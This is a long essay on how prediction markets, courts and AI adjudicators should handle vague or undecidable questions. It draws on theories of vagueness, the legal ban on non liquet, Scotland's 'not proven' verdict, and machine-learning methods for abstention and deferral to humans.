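A third group of theories treats truth as a matter of degree, usually measured from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If half of the head office has moved, the statement behind a Yes share might be 0.5 true. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Smith that a person's degree of belief in a statement should equal the truth-value she expects it to have. Suppose a trader gives a 50% chance to a complete move, 20% to a half-move and 30% to no move. The expected truth-value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6. If a Yes share paid its truth-value in dollars, she should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for it.

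A split payout bears only a limited resemblance to degree theory in practice, even though it produces the same 60 cents. A split pays 50 cents whether 150 or 250 of the 400 staff have moved, as long as the adjudicator considers the case borderline. It also pays 50 cents when the rules overlooked a second Austin, although the Yes statement is then completely true on one reading and completely false on the other.

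Milne (2008), in *Bets and Boundaries*, asks how to assign probabilities to imprecisely specified events when no possible evidence could remove the imprecision. One solution, which suits refunds, treats the event as conditional, like de Finetti's called-off bet, so that the bet stands only if the case turns out to be clear. The same trader would then ignore the 20% chance of a half-move and compare the other two outcomes, which gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 cents.

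Fine argued against degrees of truth with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each half true. In the usual versions of degree theory, two statements joined by "and" are as true as the less true of them, so "the blob is pink and red" is also half true. But nothing is both pink and red, so the statement should be false. Similarly, if a market sold a share that paid when the company's only head office was in Austin and in Chicago on the same day, the share would pay 50 cents even though that is impossible.

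Using degrees also requires more precision from the adjudicator. An adjudicator who could not say whether the office had moved must now say whether it has moved to degree 0.5 or 0.6, and decide how many junior accountants count as much as one chief executive. Fine doubted that degrees make much sense for words with several dimensions. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", objecting to the many sharp lines between degrees.

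An AI system's score is not a degree of truth. Égré explains that an image classifier typically computes a probability for each category and picks the most probable one, and that where to set the threshold depends partly on the consequences of errors. An AI adjudicator can give Yes the same score of 0.5 when it cannot tell what happened in Austin and when it has established that exactly half of the staff went there. It should abstain in the first case and may need to void the question in the second.

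### The all-readings test

Supervaluationism is the easiest of these theories to turn into a procedure, because it needs neither a hidden boundary nor a measure of partial truth.

1. List the readings of the disputed words.
2. Drop those that the text or the evident purpose of the question excludes.
3. Answer the question on each remaining reading. If the answers are all the same, give that answer.
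4. If they differ, look for a rule that ranks the readings, and follow it.
5. If there is no such rule, void the question.

Suppose that on 30 June the chief executive and 200 of the 400 staff work in Austin, the other 200 work in Chicago, and the company's official filings still give a Chicago address. Traders propose six readings of "moved the head office", three of which are easy to reject. "The company announced a move" doesn't fit the text, which requires the move itself by 30 June. "The company opened an office in Austin" doesn't fit either, because moving an office involves leaving the old one. "Every desk and filing cabinet has left Chicago" is a possible meaning, but it defeats the purpose of the question, since one forgotten cabinet would make the answer No even if everyone recognised that the head office had moved.

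The other three survive. The table applies them to the half-move and to two easier situations.

| Reading | 20 staff moved, chief executive did not | 200 staff and chief executive moved | 390 staff and chief executive moved, filings updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive works in Austin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most head-office staff work in Austin | No | No | Yes |
| Official filings give Austin as the head office | No | No | Yes |
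| Result | No | Readings differ | Yes |

The wording is equally vague in all three situations, but it prevents an answer in only one. An adjudicator that voided every question containing a vague word would void most questions.

The test requires all the readings to give the same answer because a majority can depend on how finely the readings are divided. In the middle column, two of the three readings give No. A Yes trader could replace "the chief executive works in Austin" with separate readings for the chief executive's desk, home and diary, which would give Yes a majority of three to two.

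The adjudicator therefore has to check whether anything ranks one reading above the others. If the resolution criteria name the company's filings as the source, the third reading takes priority and the answer is No. A definition in the rules or a clarification that Polymarket published while trading was open would have the same effect. Voiding may also be unnecessary if the rules give the adjudicator discretion to choose a reading, as the law often gives judges in hard cases.

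A clause such as "otherwise, this resolves No" helps less with the half-moved office than with the missing chief executive. In the chief executive's case, the Yes condition had certainly not been met. Here traders dispute whether it has been met, and "otherwise" is as vague as "moved". A clause that required a clear move would work better: "Resolves Yes only if the head office has clearly moved. In any doubtful case, resolves No." The question would then resolve No for the half-move, although traders could still argue about what is doubtful.

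The adjudicator must also use the same reading throughout. Suppose a related market asks whether the head office will still be in Chicago on 30 June. If the adjudicator follows the chief executive in one market and the filings in the other, both will resolve Yes even though the two answers contradict each other.

### A market on the best AI model

A rule that looks exact can still be too underspecified to settle a question, as a market on the exchange Kalshi shows. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. They excluded one market because of its wording. It was titled "What will be the top AI model this month?", and its rule was that Yes would win if a model called claude-opus-4-6-thinking was top-ranked at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 30 April.

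The rule specified the model and the minute but not which ranking to use. Gu and colleagues list several plausible candidates, including LMArena, Artificial Analysis and the MMLU test, and point out that these can put different models first on the same day. They conclude that the outcome would depend on which source the operator chose, not on any fact that outsiders could check.

Theories of vagueness don't help much here, because "top-ranked" is precise once someone names a ranking, with no borderline cases and nothing half true. An epistemicist believes that "move" has a hidden boundary, but has little reason to believe that a hidden fact determines which ranking was meant. The all-readings test still works when applied to rankings instead of readings. If every plausible ranking had put the same model first at 10 a.m. on 30 April, the failure to name one would have done no harm. Otherwise,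 an adjudicator would have needed a rule for choosing among them.

The researchers' decision differs from a void ruling, however. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether a question is worth answering, and the possibility that rankings will differ is a good reason to skip it. An adjudicator can wait until the day in question and look at the rankings. Gu and colleagues contacted Kalshi about contracts of this kind, and later monthly versions of the market name the LMArena leaderboard. That removes the ambiguity from the later markets, but it is a weak reason to use LMArena for the April one, because a trader in April could not have read a rule written later.

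### Can a motivated reader make anything ambiguous?

A trader who is about to lose has a financial incentive to claim that a question is ambiguous. If a Yes share is heading for zero, a ruling that voids the question and splits the payout raises the share's value to 50 cents. Almost any text can be read in more than one way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many signs could in principle bear just about any interpretation. If the mere possibility of another reading were enough to void a question, almost any losing trader could avoid a full loss.

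This is a strong objection to a test that only lists readings, which is why the second step matters. The same problem arises among philosophers. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, warns that gratuitous claims of ambiguity lead to overly simple solutions, and that genuine ambiguities must be distinguished from spurious ones. An adjudicator can ask whether a careful reader could have held the proposed reading while the market was open, without knowing which side it would favour. "Austin, Minnesota" passes if the company has a plant there. A claim that "Austin" meant a conference room of that name in Chicago fails unless the rest of the rules supports it.

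Disagreement among traders is poor evidence of ambiguity, because some of them may not have read the rules. Gu and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April 2026. He had signed one on Saturday 18 April, and it was still in the news. On 22 April, Yes shares cost 66 cents, and the researchers' agent bought No on the theory that other traders were counting Saturday's order. The president signed none that week, and the market settled as No. The dates in the contract exclude Saturday's order, even though a disappointed trader could have argued that "this week" loosely includes the Saturday before.

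Another of the paper's examples, which required closer reading, was a market on whether the US petroleum reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so most traders expected No, and Yes shares cost 12 cents. But the official weekly report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Fridays. The government had awarded the first contracts on the Friday of the latest measurement, so any oil shipped that day left too late to count. The report showed 415.44 million barrels, and the price of Yes rose to 87 cents. The report was the market's settlement source, which resolved any ambiguity over whether "the level on 1 April" meant the oil in the ground or the reported figure.

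Whoever claims that a reading is admissible should therefore bear the burden of proof. This reverses Fine's advice to treat every doubtful case as borderline. His rule protects a definition of truth from error, and nobody profits from inventing borderline cases for that definition. Because somebody does profit from inventing them in a market, the adjudicator should reject a doubtful reading unless its supporters can cite something in the text, the purpose or ordinary usage that would have led a disinterested reader to it.

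Even with that rule, two honest adjudicators may disagree about whether a reading belongs on the list. Traders have argued over whether Volodymyr Zelensky's jacket was a suit and whether Cardi B's appearance at a halftime show was a performance. In both disputes, each side used the word in a sense that English speakers would recognise.

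## Why are courts usually forbidden to say that there is no answer?

Suppose the city of Austin, Texas, had promised the company $1 million if it moved its head office there by 30 June. The company moves half of the office, the city refuses to pay, and the company sues. The judge has the same facts and vague verb as the voters in a prediction market, but she has no option like UMA's p3, so she must either order the city to pay or dismiss the claim.

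Lawyers call a court's statement that it has no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Most legal systems forbid judges to make one, even though judges often apply rules as vague as any market's. So anyone who defends void rulings has to explain why an adjudicator of bets needs an option that most judges don't have.

### From a Roman oath to a French offence

Roman judges could decline to decide a case. Aulus Gellius, a second-century author, described doing so in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). When he was a young judge in private lawsuits, a man of excellent reputation claimed repayment of a loan but had no documents or witnesses. The defendant, a notorious cheat, denied the debt. Experienced advisers told Gellius to dismiss the claim for lack of proof, while the philosopher Favorinus thought he should believe the claimant because he was the better man. Gellius could not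 bring himself to do either, so he swore that the matter was not clear to him, and the oath released him from the case.

The title of Zabłocki (1996), *Iudex qui iuravit sibi non liquere* ("the judge who swore that it was not clear to him"), comes from this episode. The words "to him" show that Gellius was abstaining, and another judge could take over the case.

Rabello (2004) writes in *Non Liquet* that it is "practically inconceivable" for a judge in a modern legal system to refuse judgment because of doubt. Rabello notes that the judge must still allow or reject the claim, whether the doubt concerns the facts or the law.

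Article 4 of the French Civil Code, which dates from 1804, allows prosecutors to charge a judge with denial of justice if he refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Before the Code, judges in revolutionary France could refer doubtful points of law to the legislature. This form of escalation kept the parties waiting while politicians dealt with a question that affected their lawsuit.

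Some arbitrators are under the same ban. ICSID, a World Bank body, administers disputes between foreign investors and governments under a 1965 convention. Article 42(2) bars tribunals from finding non liquet "on the ground of silence or obscurity of the law".

### A refusal favours whoever has the money

In the grant case, the city has the $1 million. If the judge declines to rule, the city keeps it, just as if it had won. The company is arguably worse off than if it had lost, because a losing party receives reasons and can usually appeal. Refusing to rule therefore has the same effect as ruling for whoever benefits from leaving things as they are, except that the judge does not have to defend the result.

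People also accept courts partly as a substitute for taking what they think they are owed. If a court refuses to decide, they have a reason to go back to taking it themselves. And a judge who may refuse to rule because the law is unclear can use that as an excuse to avoid offending a powerful party, which is presumably why the French article uses the word "pretext".

All of these arguments depend on one side having to win, so they are weaker when a court only gives advice, as in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The United Nations General Assembly had asked the court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court replied that this would generally be unlawful, but that it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with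 the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it.

The court attributed its uncertainty to the current state of international law and to the facts available to it. It did not separate these grounds, though the first is a reason to void a question and the second is a reason to abstain. The court insisted, however, that being unable to give a complete answer is different from refusing to answer.

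Judge Guillaume, who voted against the paragraph, reasoned that states remain free to act as they think fit where the law provides no guidance, so the court had implicitly allowed nuclear weapons in that extreme case. President Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried the paragraph, insisted that nobody should read it as opening the way to recognising such weapons as lawful. They disagreed about the default that applies when the law gives no answer. If whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted, a court that says it cannot answer has in effect permitted the act, whatever it intended.

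Judge Vereshchetin defended the non-answer by arguing that the court was not resolving an actual dispute, so it should state the law as it found it and should not fill gaps in it. Other judges denied that there was a gap. Judge Koroma thought the existing law was precise enough to make every use of nuclear weapons unlawful, and Judge Shahabuddeen thought the court could and should have answered one way or the other. Vice-President Schwebel wrote that if the court had nothing to say on the main point, it would have done better to give no opinion.

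### Does the law run out?

Legal philosophers have long argued about the kind of gap that divided the judges. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher of law, used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car, because the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where its application is open. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that no existing law settles cases in the fringe, so the judge has to choose, and by choosing she makes a little new law.

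Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is an 1889 New York case in which a young man poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that a judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the legal system as a whole. He thought that in a developed system the arguments for the two sides would almost never balance exactly, so hard cases nearly always have a right answer.

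Dworkin also denied that a vague word must leave the law vague. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and two people sign a contract on a Sunday. Even if that contract is a borderline case, the legal system may contain a principle that such a statute applies only to clear cases, which would make the contract valid. An adjudicator can accept this without deciding which theory of vagueness is correct.

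The duty to decide doesn't depend on the law already containing an answer, and both Dworkin's and Hart's views can support it. If Dworkin is right, one party is entitled to win, and a judge who refuses to rule withholds something that already belongs to that party. If Hart is right, the existing law may contain no answer, but the judge has the authority to supply one, so the lack of an existing answer doesn't excuse her from ruling.

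Both arguments lose force when we move from courts to markets. Dworkin discussed a chess tournament in which a player forfeits if he "unreasonably" annoys his opponent, and one grandmaster keeps smiling at another in a way that unnerves him. Dworkin thought the referee should ask what sort of game chess is, and whether a game of intellect leaves room for psychological intimidation. That is sensible for chess, which has centuries of practice behind it, but a market on a head office has perhaps two paragraphs of rules and a few earlier rulings. Dworkin accepted that ties would be more common in a less developed legal system, and most markets are far less developed than any legal system.

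Hart's judge gets her power to make law from institutions that can correct her. A higher court can overrule her, and a legislature can change the rule. A market's adjudicator has only the powers that the traders accepted when they joined. If those include the power to declare a question void, the adjudicator has less reason to claim a power to make new rules.

### Deciding without certainty

When a judge must decide a case but doesn't know what happened, she relies mainly on the burden of proof, a rule that sets in advance who loses if the evidence leaves her in doubt. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant has to show that her account of the facts is more likely than not to be true. Gellius's advisers were in effect recommending this rule, under which the lender should lose because he had no proof.

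In a 2008 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the party with the burden of proof fails to prove that something happened, the court treats it as not having happened. This would be a strange way to form beliefs, but it is workable for settling disputes. It treats the two sides equally only in that both know beforehand who bears the risk that the evidence will fall short.

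The burden of proof also saves a judge from having to choose between two implausible explanations. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1985, the ship *Popi M* had sunk in calm water. Her owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and their insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge found a collision extremely improbable, but he accepted it because he thought the insurers' theory was close to impossible. The Lords reversed him. He could have found that the owners had not proved their case, and they would then have lost. An AI adjudicator that always picks the most likely of the available explanations makes the same mistake when that explanation is still improbable.

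Courts have other devices for contracts that are incomplete or unclear. Default rules supply what the parties left out. If a buyer and seller of goods agree on everything except the price, English law requires the buyer to pay a reasonable one. Courts may also read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, as they often do in insurance cases. If a policy covers "storm damage" and the words could fairly include a flooded basement, the homeowner wins, because the insurer could have written something clearer.

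In the grant case, everybody knows how many staff moved, so the burden of proving facts doesn't help the judge. But if the city's lawyers wrote the terms and every other method of interpretation has failed, she may read "moved its head office" in the company's favour. That rule can't settle a bet between traders, because the platform wrote the question but holds no position that a ruling could count against, and the traders on both sides simply accepted the wording. A market needs its own tie-breaker, such as a clause that resolves doubtful cases to No.

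### Courts do void contracts

Judges sometimes do conclude that the parties' words settle nothing. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case, a buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyer meant the first and the seller meant the second, which is the same problem as in the example of the two Austins. The court found for the buyer, who did not have to take the December cotton. It gave no reasons, and lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two men never agreed on the same thing.

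A contract can also be too vague to enforce. In 1941 the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms vary widely and the parties had not agreed on any. Courts are reluctant to do this. In 1932 the same court enforced a loosely worded option to buy timber, using the parties' earlier dealings to fill in the details.

In all these cases the court still decided the lawsuit. The question "Which ship did the contract mean?" had no answer, but "Must the buyer pay for this cotton?" did, and the answer was no. The ban on non liquet applies to the second kind of question, which determines who gets what.

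A prediction market also has two questions. "Did the head office move?" may have no answer, but "What does each share pay?" must have one. A p3 ruling on UMA settles the second question on the basis that the first has no answer, so it resembles the decision about the cotton more than Gellius's oath. Similarly, a court that finds there was never a contract can often order the return of money that one side has already handed over. The closer parallel to a forbidden refusal would be a market that voters return as "too early" again and again, so that nobody is ever paid.

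### What a third verdict does to jurors

An option to say neither yes nor no may also tempt people who could have answered. The best evidence comes from Scotland, where until recently a criminal jury could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect. *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) describes the third verdict as a historical accident. In the seventeenth century, Scottish juries began to rule on whether individual facts were proven, and the wording survived after a trial in 1728 re-established their right to find an accused person not guilty. Judges told juries that it made no difference which acquittal they chose, and appeal courts discouraged attempts to explain how the two differed.

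The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* tested the effect on 64 mock juries in 2018. Members of the public watched a film of about an hour in which actors staged either a rape trial or an assault trial, and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries could choose from all three verdicts, and half could choose only guilty or not guilty. The researchers designed the trials so that the evidence was finely balanced, and recorded the individual views of the 863 jurors who deliberated, before and after the discussion.

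| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Juries returning guilty | 3 | 4 |
| Juries returning not guilty | 24 | 2 |
| Juries returning not proven | – | 24 |
| Juries with no verdict in time | 5 | 2 |
| Jurors favouring guilty before deliberation | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors favouring guilty after deliberation | 31% | 22% |

Juries that could return a verdict of not proven rarely returned not guilty. The effect on convictions is less certain. The number of guilty verdicts hardly differed with and without the not proven option, but the Scottish Government points out that 64 juries are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Individual jurors' support for a guilty verdict was about ten percentage points lower when not proven was available, even before they deliberated, so some of those who chose it would probably have voted to convict without it.

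The Scottish Government also reviewed earlier experiments, which were smaller and gave mixed results. In one from 2008, 35% of jurors favoured conviction when they had two verdicts to choose from and 22% when they had three, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Two others, from 2008 and 2019, found no significant difference. A 2007 study of 104 people found that the not proven verdict drew more people away from not guilty than from guilty.

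Some jurors in the recordings chose not proven because they thought the accused was probably guilty but the evidence fell short, which is already grounds for a "not guilty" verdict. Others wanted to finish deliberating. Chalmers and colleagues quote one juror who said that without the verdict "We would be here all week", and others who called it a "cop-out" and "a fudged decision". The Scottish judge Lord Cockburn had complained in 1846 that it let jurors soothe their consciences by choosing a middle course between the two real answers.

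These findings apply to void rulings only with some adjustment. Not proven accounted for about 30% of acquittals by real juries between 2015 and 2020, far less than in the experiment, where the evidence was unusually even. Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, reports that the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland thought the research a poor basis for changing the system. Not proven was also a statement about evidence, so it resembled abstaining more than voiding, and a juror who chose it over not guilty did not affect anyone's sentence. A void ruling, however, changes what both sides receive, which might make adjudicators more careful with it or might make it even more attractive as a compromise.

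One defender of the "not proven" verdict told Scottish Legal News that jurors in every criminal trial answer a yes-or-no question, whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and that "not proven" is the clearest way to say no. He would have had juries choose between "proven" and "not proven". His point suggests that the harm came from having two names for an acquittal without defining the difference, a mistake that a market's void rule can avoid.

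Scotland has since abolished the not proven verdict. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* explains that, under an act passed by the Scottish Parliament in September 2025, juries in new trials from 1 January 2026 choose only between guilty and not guilty. The act also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the fifteen jurors to ten, because abolition might otherwise have removed a protection against wrongful convictions. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025), who had argued in print for abolition, say that the combined effect of the two changes is hard to predict.

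### Which reasons apply to a bet?

The argument about the status quo is much weaker for a bet. Traders have already paid for their shares, and neither side holds the other's money. If the rules allow it, an adjudicator who finds no answer can send the money back. The judge in the grant case cannot do this because the city never handed anything over. Traders can also read the void rule before they buy, whereas the city did not choose to be sued. And a void ruling need not leave traders with nowhere to take a complaint, since those who think the platform broke its own rules can still go to court, as some of Kalshi's customers have.

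But sending the money back helps whoever was about to lose, and it fails people who bought shares as protection. Suppose the owner of a café beside the Chicago head office buys Yes shares, so that a payout will make up for lost customers if the staff leave. Half of them leave, her sales fall, and the adjudicator voids the question. She gets her stake back, but not the protection she paid for. For her, the market was a kind of insurance, and a court would try hard to give an insurance policy a definite meaning before declaring it too vague.

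The worry about evasion applies fully to a p3, which is as convenient for a tired voter as "not proven" was for a tired juror. It can look like caution when the voter has only stopped reading. An adjudicator should therefore have to say which readings remain plausible and why no rule decides between them. Jurors, unlike judges, don't have to give reasons, which may be part of why "not proven" was so easy to use.

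### AI arbitrators

An AI system that settles ordinary legal disputes is in the same position as a judge, since one party usually has the money already. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes. It had trained the system on its past construction awards and on expert-labelled examples.

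The AAA keeps many difficult cases away from its AI arbitrator. The system handles only disputes that the parties argue entirely through documents, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that this excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR*, by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that claims must be low in value and involve no complex factual or legal issues, and that a human arbitrator takes the case unless both parties agree to use the AI.

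The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case, once admitted, proceeds to an award. The parties submit their documents, check the AI's summaries of them, and review its analysis of the issues. A human arbitrator then evaluates the outcome and issues the award. The process has no step where the software declares a case undecidable and sends it back to the parties. In prediction-market terms, the AAA escalates every case to the human arbitrator, whether or not the AI is sure of its answer.

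If the software cannot decide who caused a delay on a building site, the parties still get a decision, and the human arbitrator can fall back on the burden of proof as any judge would. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) makes this human arbitrator responsible for detecting and correcting the AI's errors before issuing the award. Having a human arbitrator satisfies the duty to decide, but it relies on that person to notice when a draft rests on a guess. That would be easier if the software marked the points on which it would otherwise have abstained.

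## How does selective classification decide when to withhold an answer?

Software that marks its own doubtful points needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. Selective classification, a branch of machine learning, supplies such rules. A classifier is a program that gives each case one label from a fixed list, such as Yes or No. A selective classifier can also abstain, giving no label.

### Chow's rule

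The basic rule goes back to C.-K. Chow's work on pattern recognition by machines. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rule for rejecting a case. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and d for withholding an answer. An adjudicator thinks Yes is the more likely answer and gives it probability p.

- If it answers Yes, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
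- If it withholds the answer, its cost is d.

Answering has a lower expected loss than withholding when 1 − p is less than d, so the adjudicator should answer only when its top probability is at least 1 − d. If a human review costs a fifth as much as a wrong payout, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. An adjudicator that estimates a one-in-three chance of being wrong would withhold its answer in that case, but it would answer if d were 0.4. With only two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so withholding never helps if d is above 0.5.

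The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general form, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and withhold it if that loss exceeds the loss from withholding. Suppose a wrong Yes has a loss of 1 and a wrong No has a loss of 0.2. An adjudicator that gives Yes a 70% chance then has an expected loss of 0.3 for ruling Yes and 0.14 for ruling No. Unless withholding has a loss below 0.14, it would rule No, although it thinks Yes is more likely.

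Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the rule withholds an answer at each threshold. If an adjudicator's probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong on a tenth of the questions where its top probability is 90%, so nobody has to check its answers to know how many are wrong. But language models' probabilities are often inaccurate.

### Coverage and selective risk

It is often hard to choose a numerical penalty for withholding an answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of choosing one for a car's autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The alternative is to decide how many errors are acceptable and let the system answer as many questions as it can within that limit.

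This approach uses two measures. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define them with a selection function g(x), which in the simplest case is 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it withholds. Let f(x) be the system's answer, y the right answer, and ℓ a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then:

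- coverage = E[g(x)]
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] ÷ coverage

E stands for the average over all questions. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 of those 80 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some earlier methods don't divide by coverage, and instead limit the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. In the example, that probability is 4%. A system that answered only 10 questions and got 4 wrong would also score 4%, but 40% of its rulings would be wrong, and that is the rate that would matter to traders whose market it settled.

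A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. At full coverage, the system answers every question, including those it gets wrong. If it must never err, it can answer only the questions it is guaranteed to get right. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some common types of classifier, such a system has to withhold every answer in unfavourable cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on the curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network mislabelled about 6.5% of them when it withheld no answers. They set several limits on the error rate and tested the system on photographs they had not used to choose the thresholds.

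| Limit on selective risk | Selective risk in the test | Coverage in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% |

An operator who looks only at the overall error rate may not notice how often the system is wrong on the hardest cases it answers. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% adds some answers, and fewer than one in ten of them are wrong. Raising it from 5% to 6% adds about 1.9 percentage points of coverage and 0.9 points of error, so roughly half of the extra answers are wrong.

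Selective classification needs only a confidence score that ranks cases correctly. A system that reports 99% confidence on easy questions and 95% on coin tosses is badly overconfident about the coin tosses, but a threshold of 97% would still separate the two.

Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form whether an operator sets a penalty for withholding, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. In each case, the system should answer when the expected loss from answering is below some threshold and withhold when it is above. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the system may have to choose at random which of them to answer. An operator who sets a maximum error rate has therefore also set a penalty for withholding, perhaps without knowing what it is.

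### Overlapping cases and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can be unreliable on a case for different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection".

In ambiguity rejection, the classifier withholds an answer because it cannot tell the labels apart. Suppose an AI adjudicator learned from past office moves, and the only evidence about Austin is a photograph of moving vans outside the Chicago building. If half of the companies with vans outside had moved their head offices and half had only replaced their furniture, the two groups overlap, and more photographs of vans won't separate them. The adjudicator needs another kind of evidence, such as a staff list. The same problem arises if the classifier is too simple to learn the real pattern. The question's wording can be clear in both cases, so "ambiguity"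 has a different meaning here than it does for the two Austins.

Novelty rejection is for cases unlike anything in the training data. For example, the company might announce that its head office is now a ship, which no company in the adjudicator's records has done. More data would help here if it included similar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues also list broken sensors, changes in the world since training, and inputs designed to mislead the classifier.

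The two kinds of rejection can require different mechanisms. A filter that runs before the classifier can detect novelty just by comparing a new case with the training data. To detect overlap, the system usually has to examine the classifier's output, so it depends on how well that output measures confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction combines both kinds of rejection in one procedure and controls the error rate. It produces the set of labels that the evidence does not rule out, rather than a single label. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works for questions with two answers.

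Suppose the adjudicator has 99 earlier questions with known answers, and some way to score how strange each question looks with its answer attached.

1. Attach Yes to the new question and compute its strangeness score.
2. Find the share of all 100 questions, including the new one, that are at least as strange. This is the p-value for Yes.
3. Do the same with No.
4. Keep every answer whose p-value is above a chosen level ε, such as 5%.

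If Yes has a p-value of 30% and No has 2%, only Yes stays in the prediction set, and the adjudicator rules Yes. If the p-values are 30% and 12%, both answers stay, and the adjudicator withholds because it cannot rule out either answer. If they are 3% and 2%, neither stays, and it withholds because the question looks unusual with either answer. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues equate the two-answer set with ambiguity rejection and the empty set with novelty rejection.

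If the questions are exchangeable, the true answer is missing from the set at most 5% of the time, whatever distribution the questions come from. Exchangeable means that the questions were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the new question is no different in kind from the old ones.

However, the 5% applies to all questions, not only the ones the adjudicator answers. A set that contains both Yes and No can never be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other sets. If half of the sets contain both answers and none are empty, an overall error rate of 5% means that 10% of the rulings are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used different and incorrect formulas for the error rate among rulings, and derived the correct ones.

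### Deferring to somebody better

Chow's d is the same for every question, even though a human reviewer answers some questions better than others. "Learning to defer" accounts for this variation. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee to each expert's expected loss on a question, and the best policy is to choose whoever has the lowest expected total.

Suppose an AI adjudicator has a 30% chance of being wrong on each of two questions. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and a human review adds a loss of 0.1. The first question is about an English lease, on which the reviewer errs 5% of the time. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, which is less than the 0.30 from answering, so the AI should defer. The second question depends on filings in Hungarian, which the reviewer can't read, and he would err 40% of the time. Deferring now has an expected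 loss of 0.50, so the AI should answer, even though it is equally confident on both questions.

Training such a system is difficult because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of mistakes changes in jumps. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, which is called "consistent" if minimizing it also produces the best decisions about when to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a consistent substitute for problems with any number of labels. Earlier ones, which used separate functions for the classifier and the rejection rule, worked only with two labels.

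Learning to defer is a theory of escalation rather than abstention, because the decision to defer depends on what the next decider would do with the question. The method still scores that decider against a right answer.

### A guarantee for AI judges

Language models now often act as judges of other models' work, for example by choosing the better of two replies. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that guarantees how often such a judge agrees with people. The operator chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement α and a tolerated chance of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then finds a confidence threshold for which

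P(judge agrees with the human majority | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

It finds the threshold as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred comparisons for which people's preferences are known, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the judge's errors among the verdicts that pass it.
3. From that count, compute an upper bound on the judge's true error rate.
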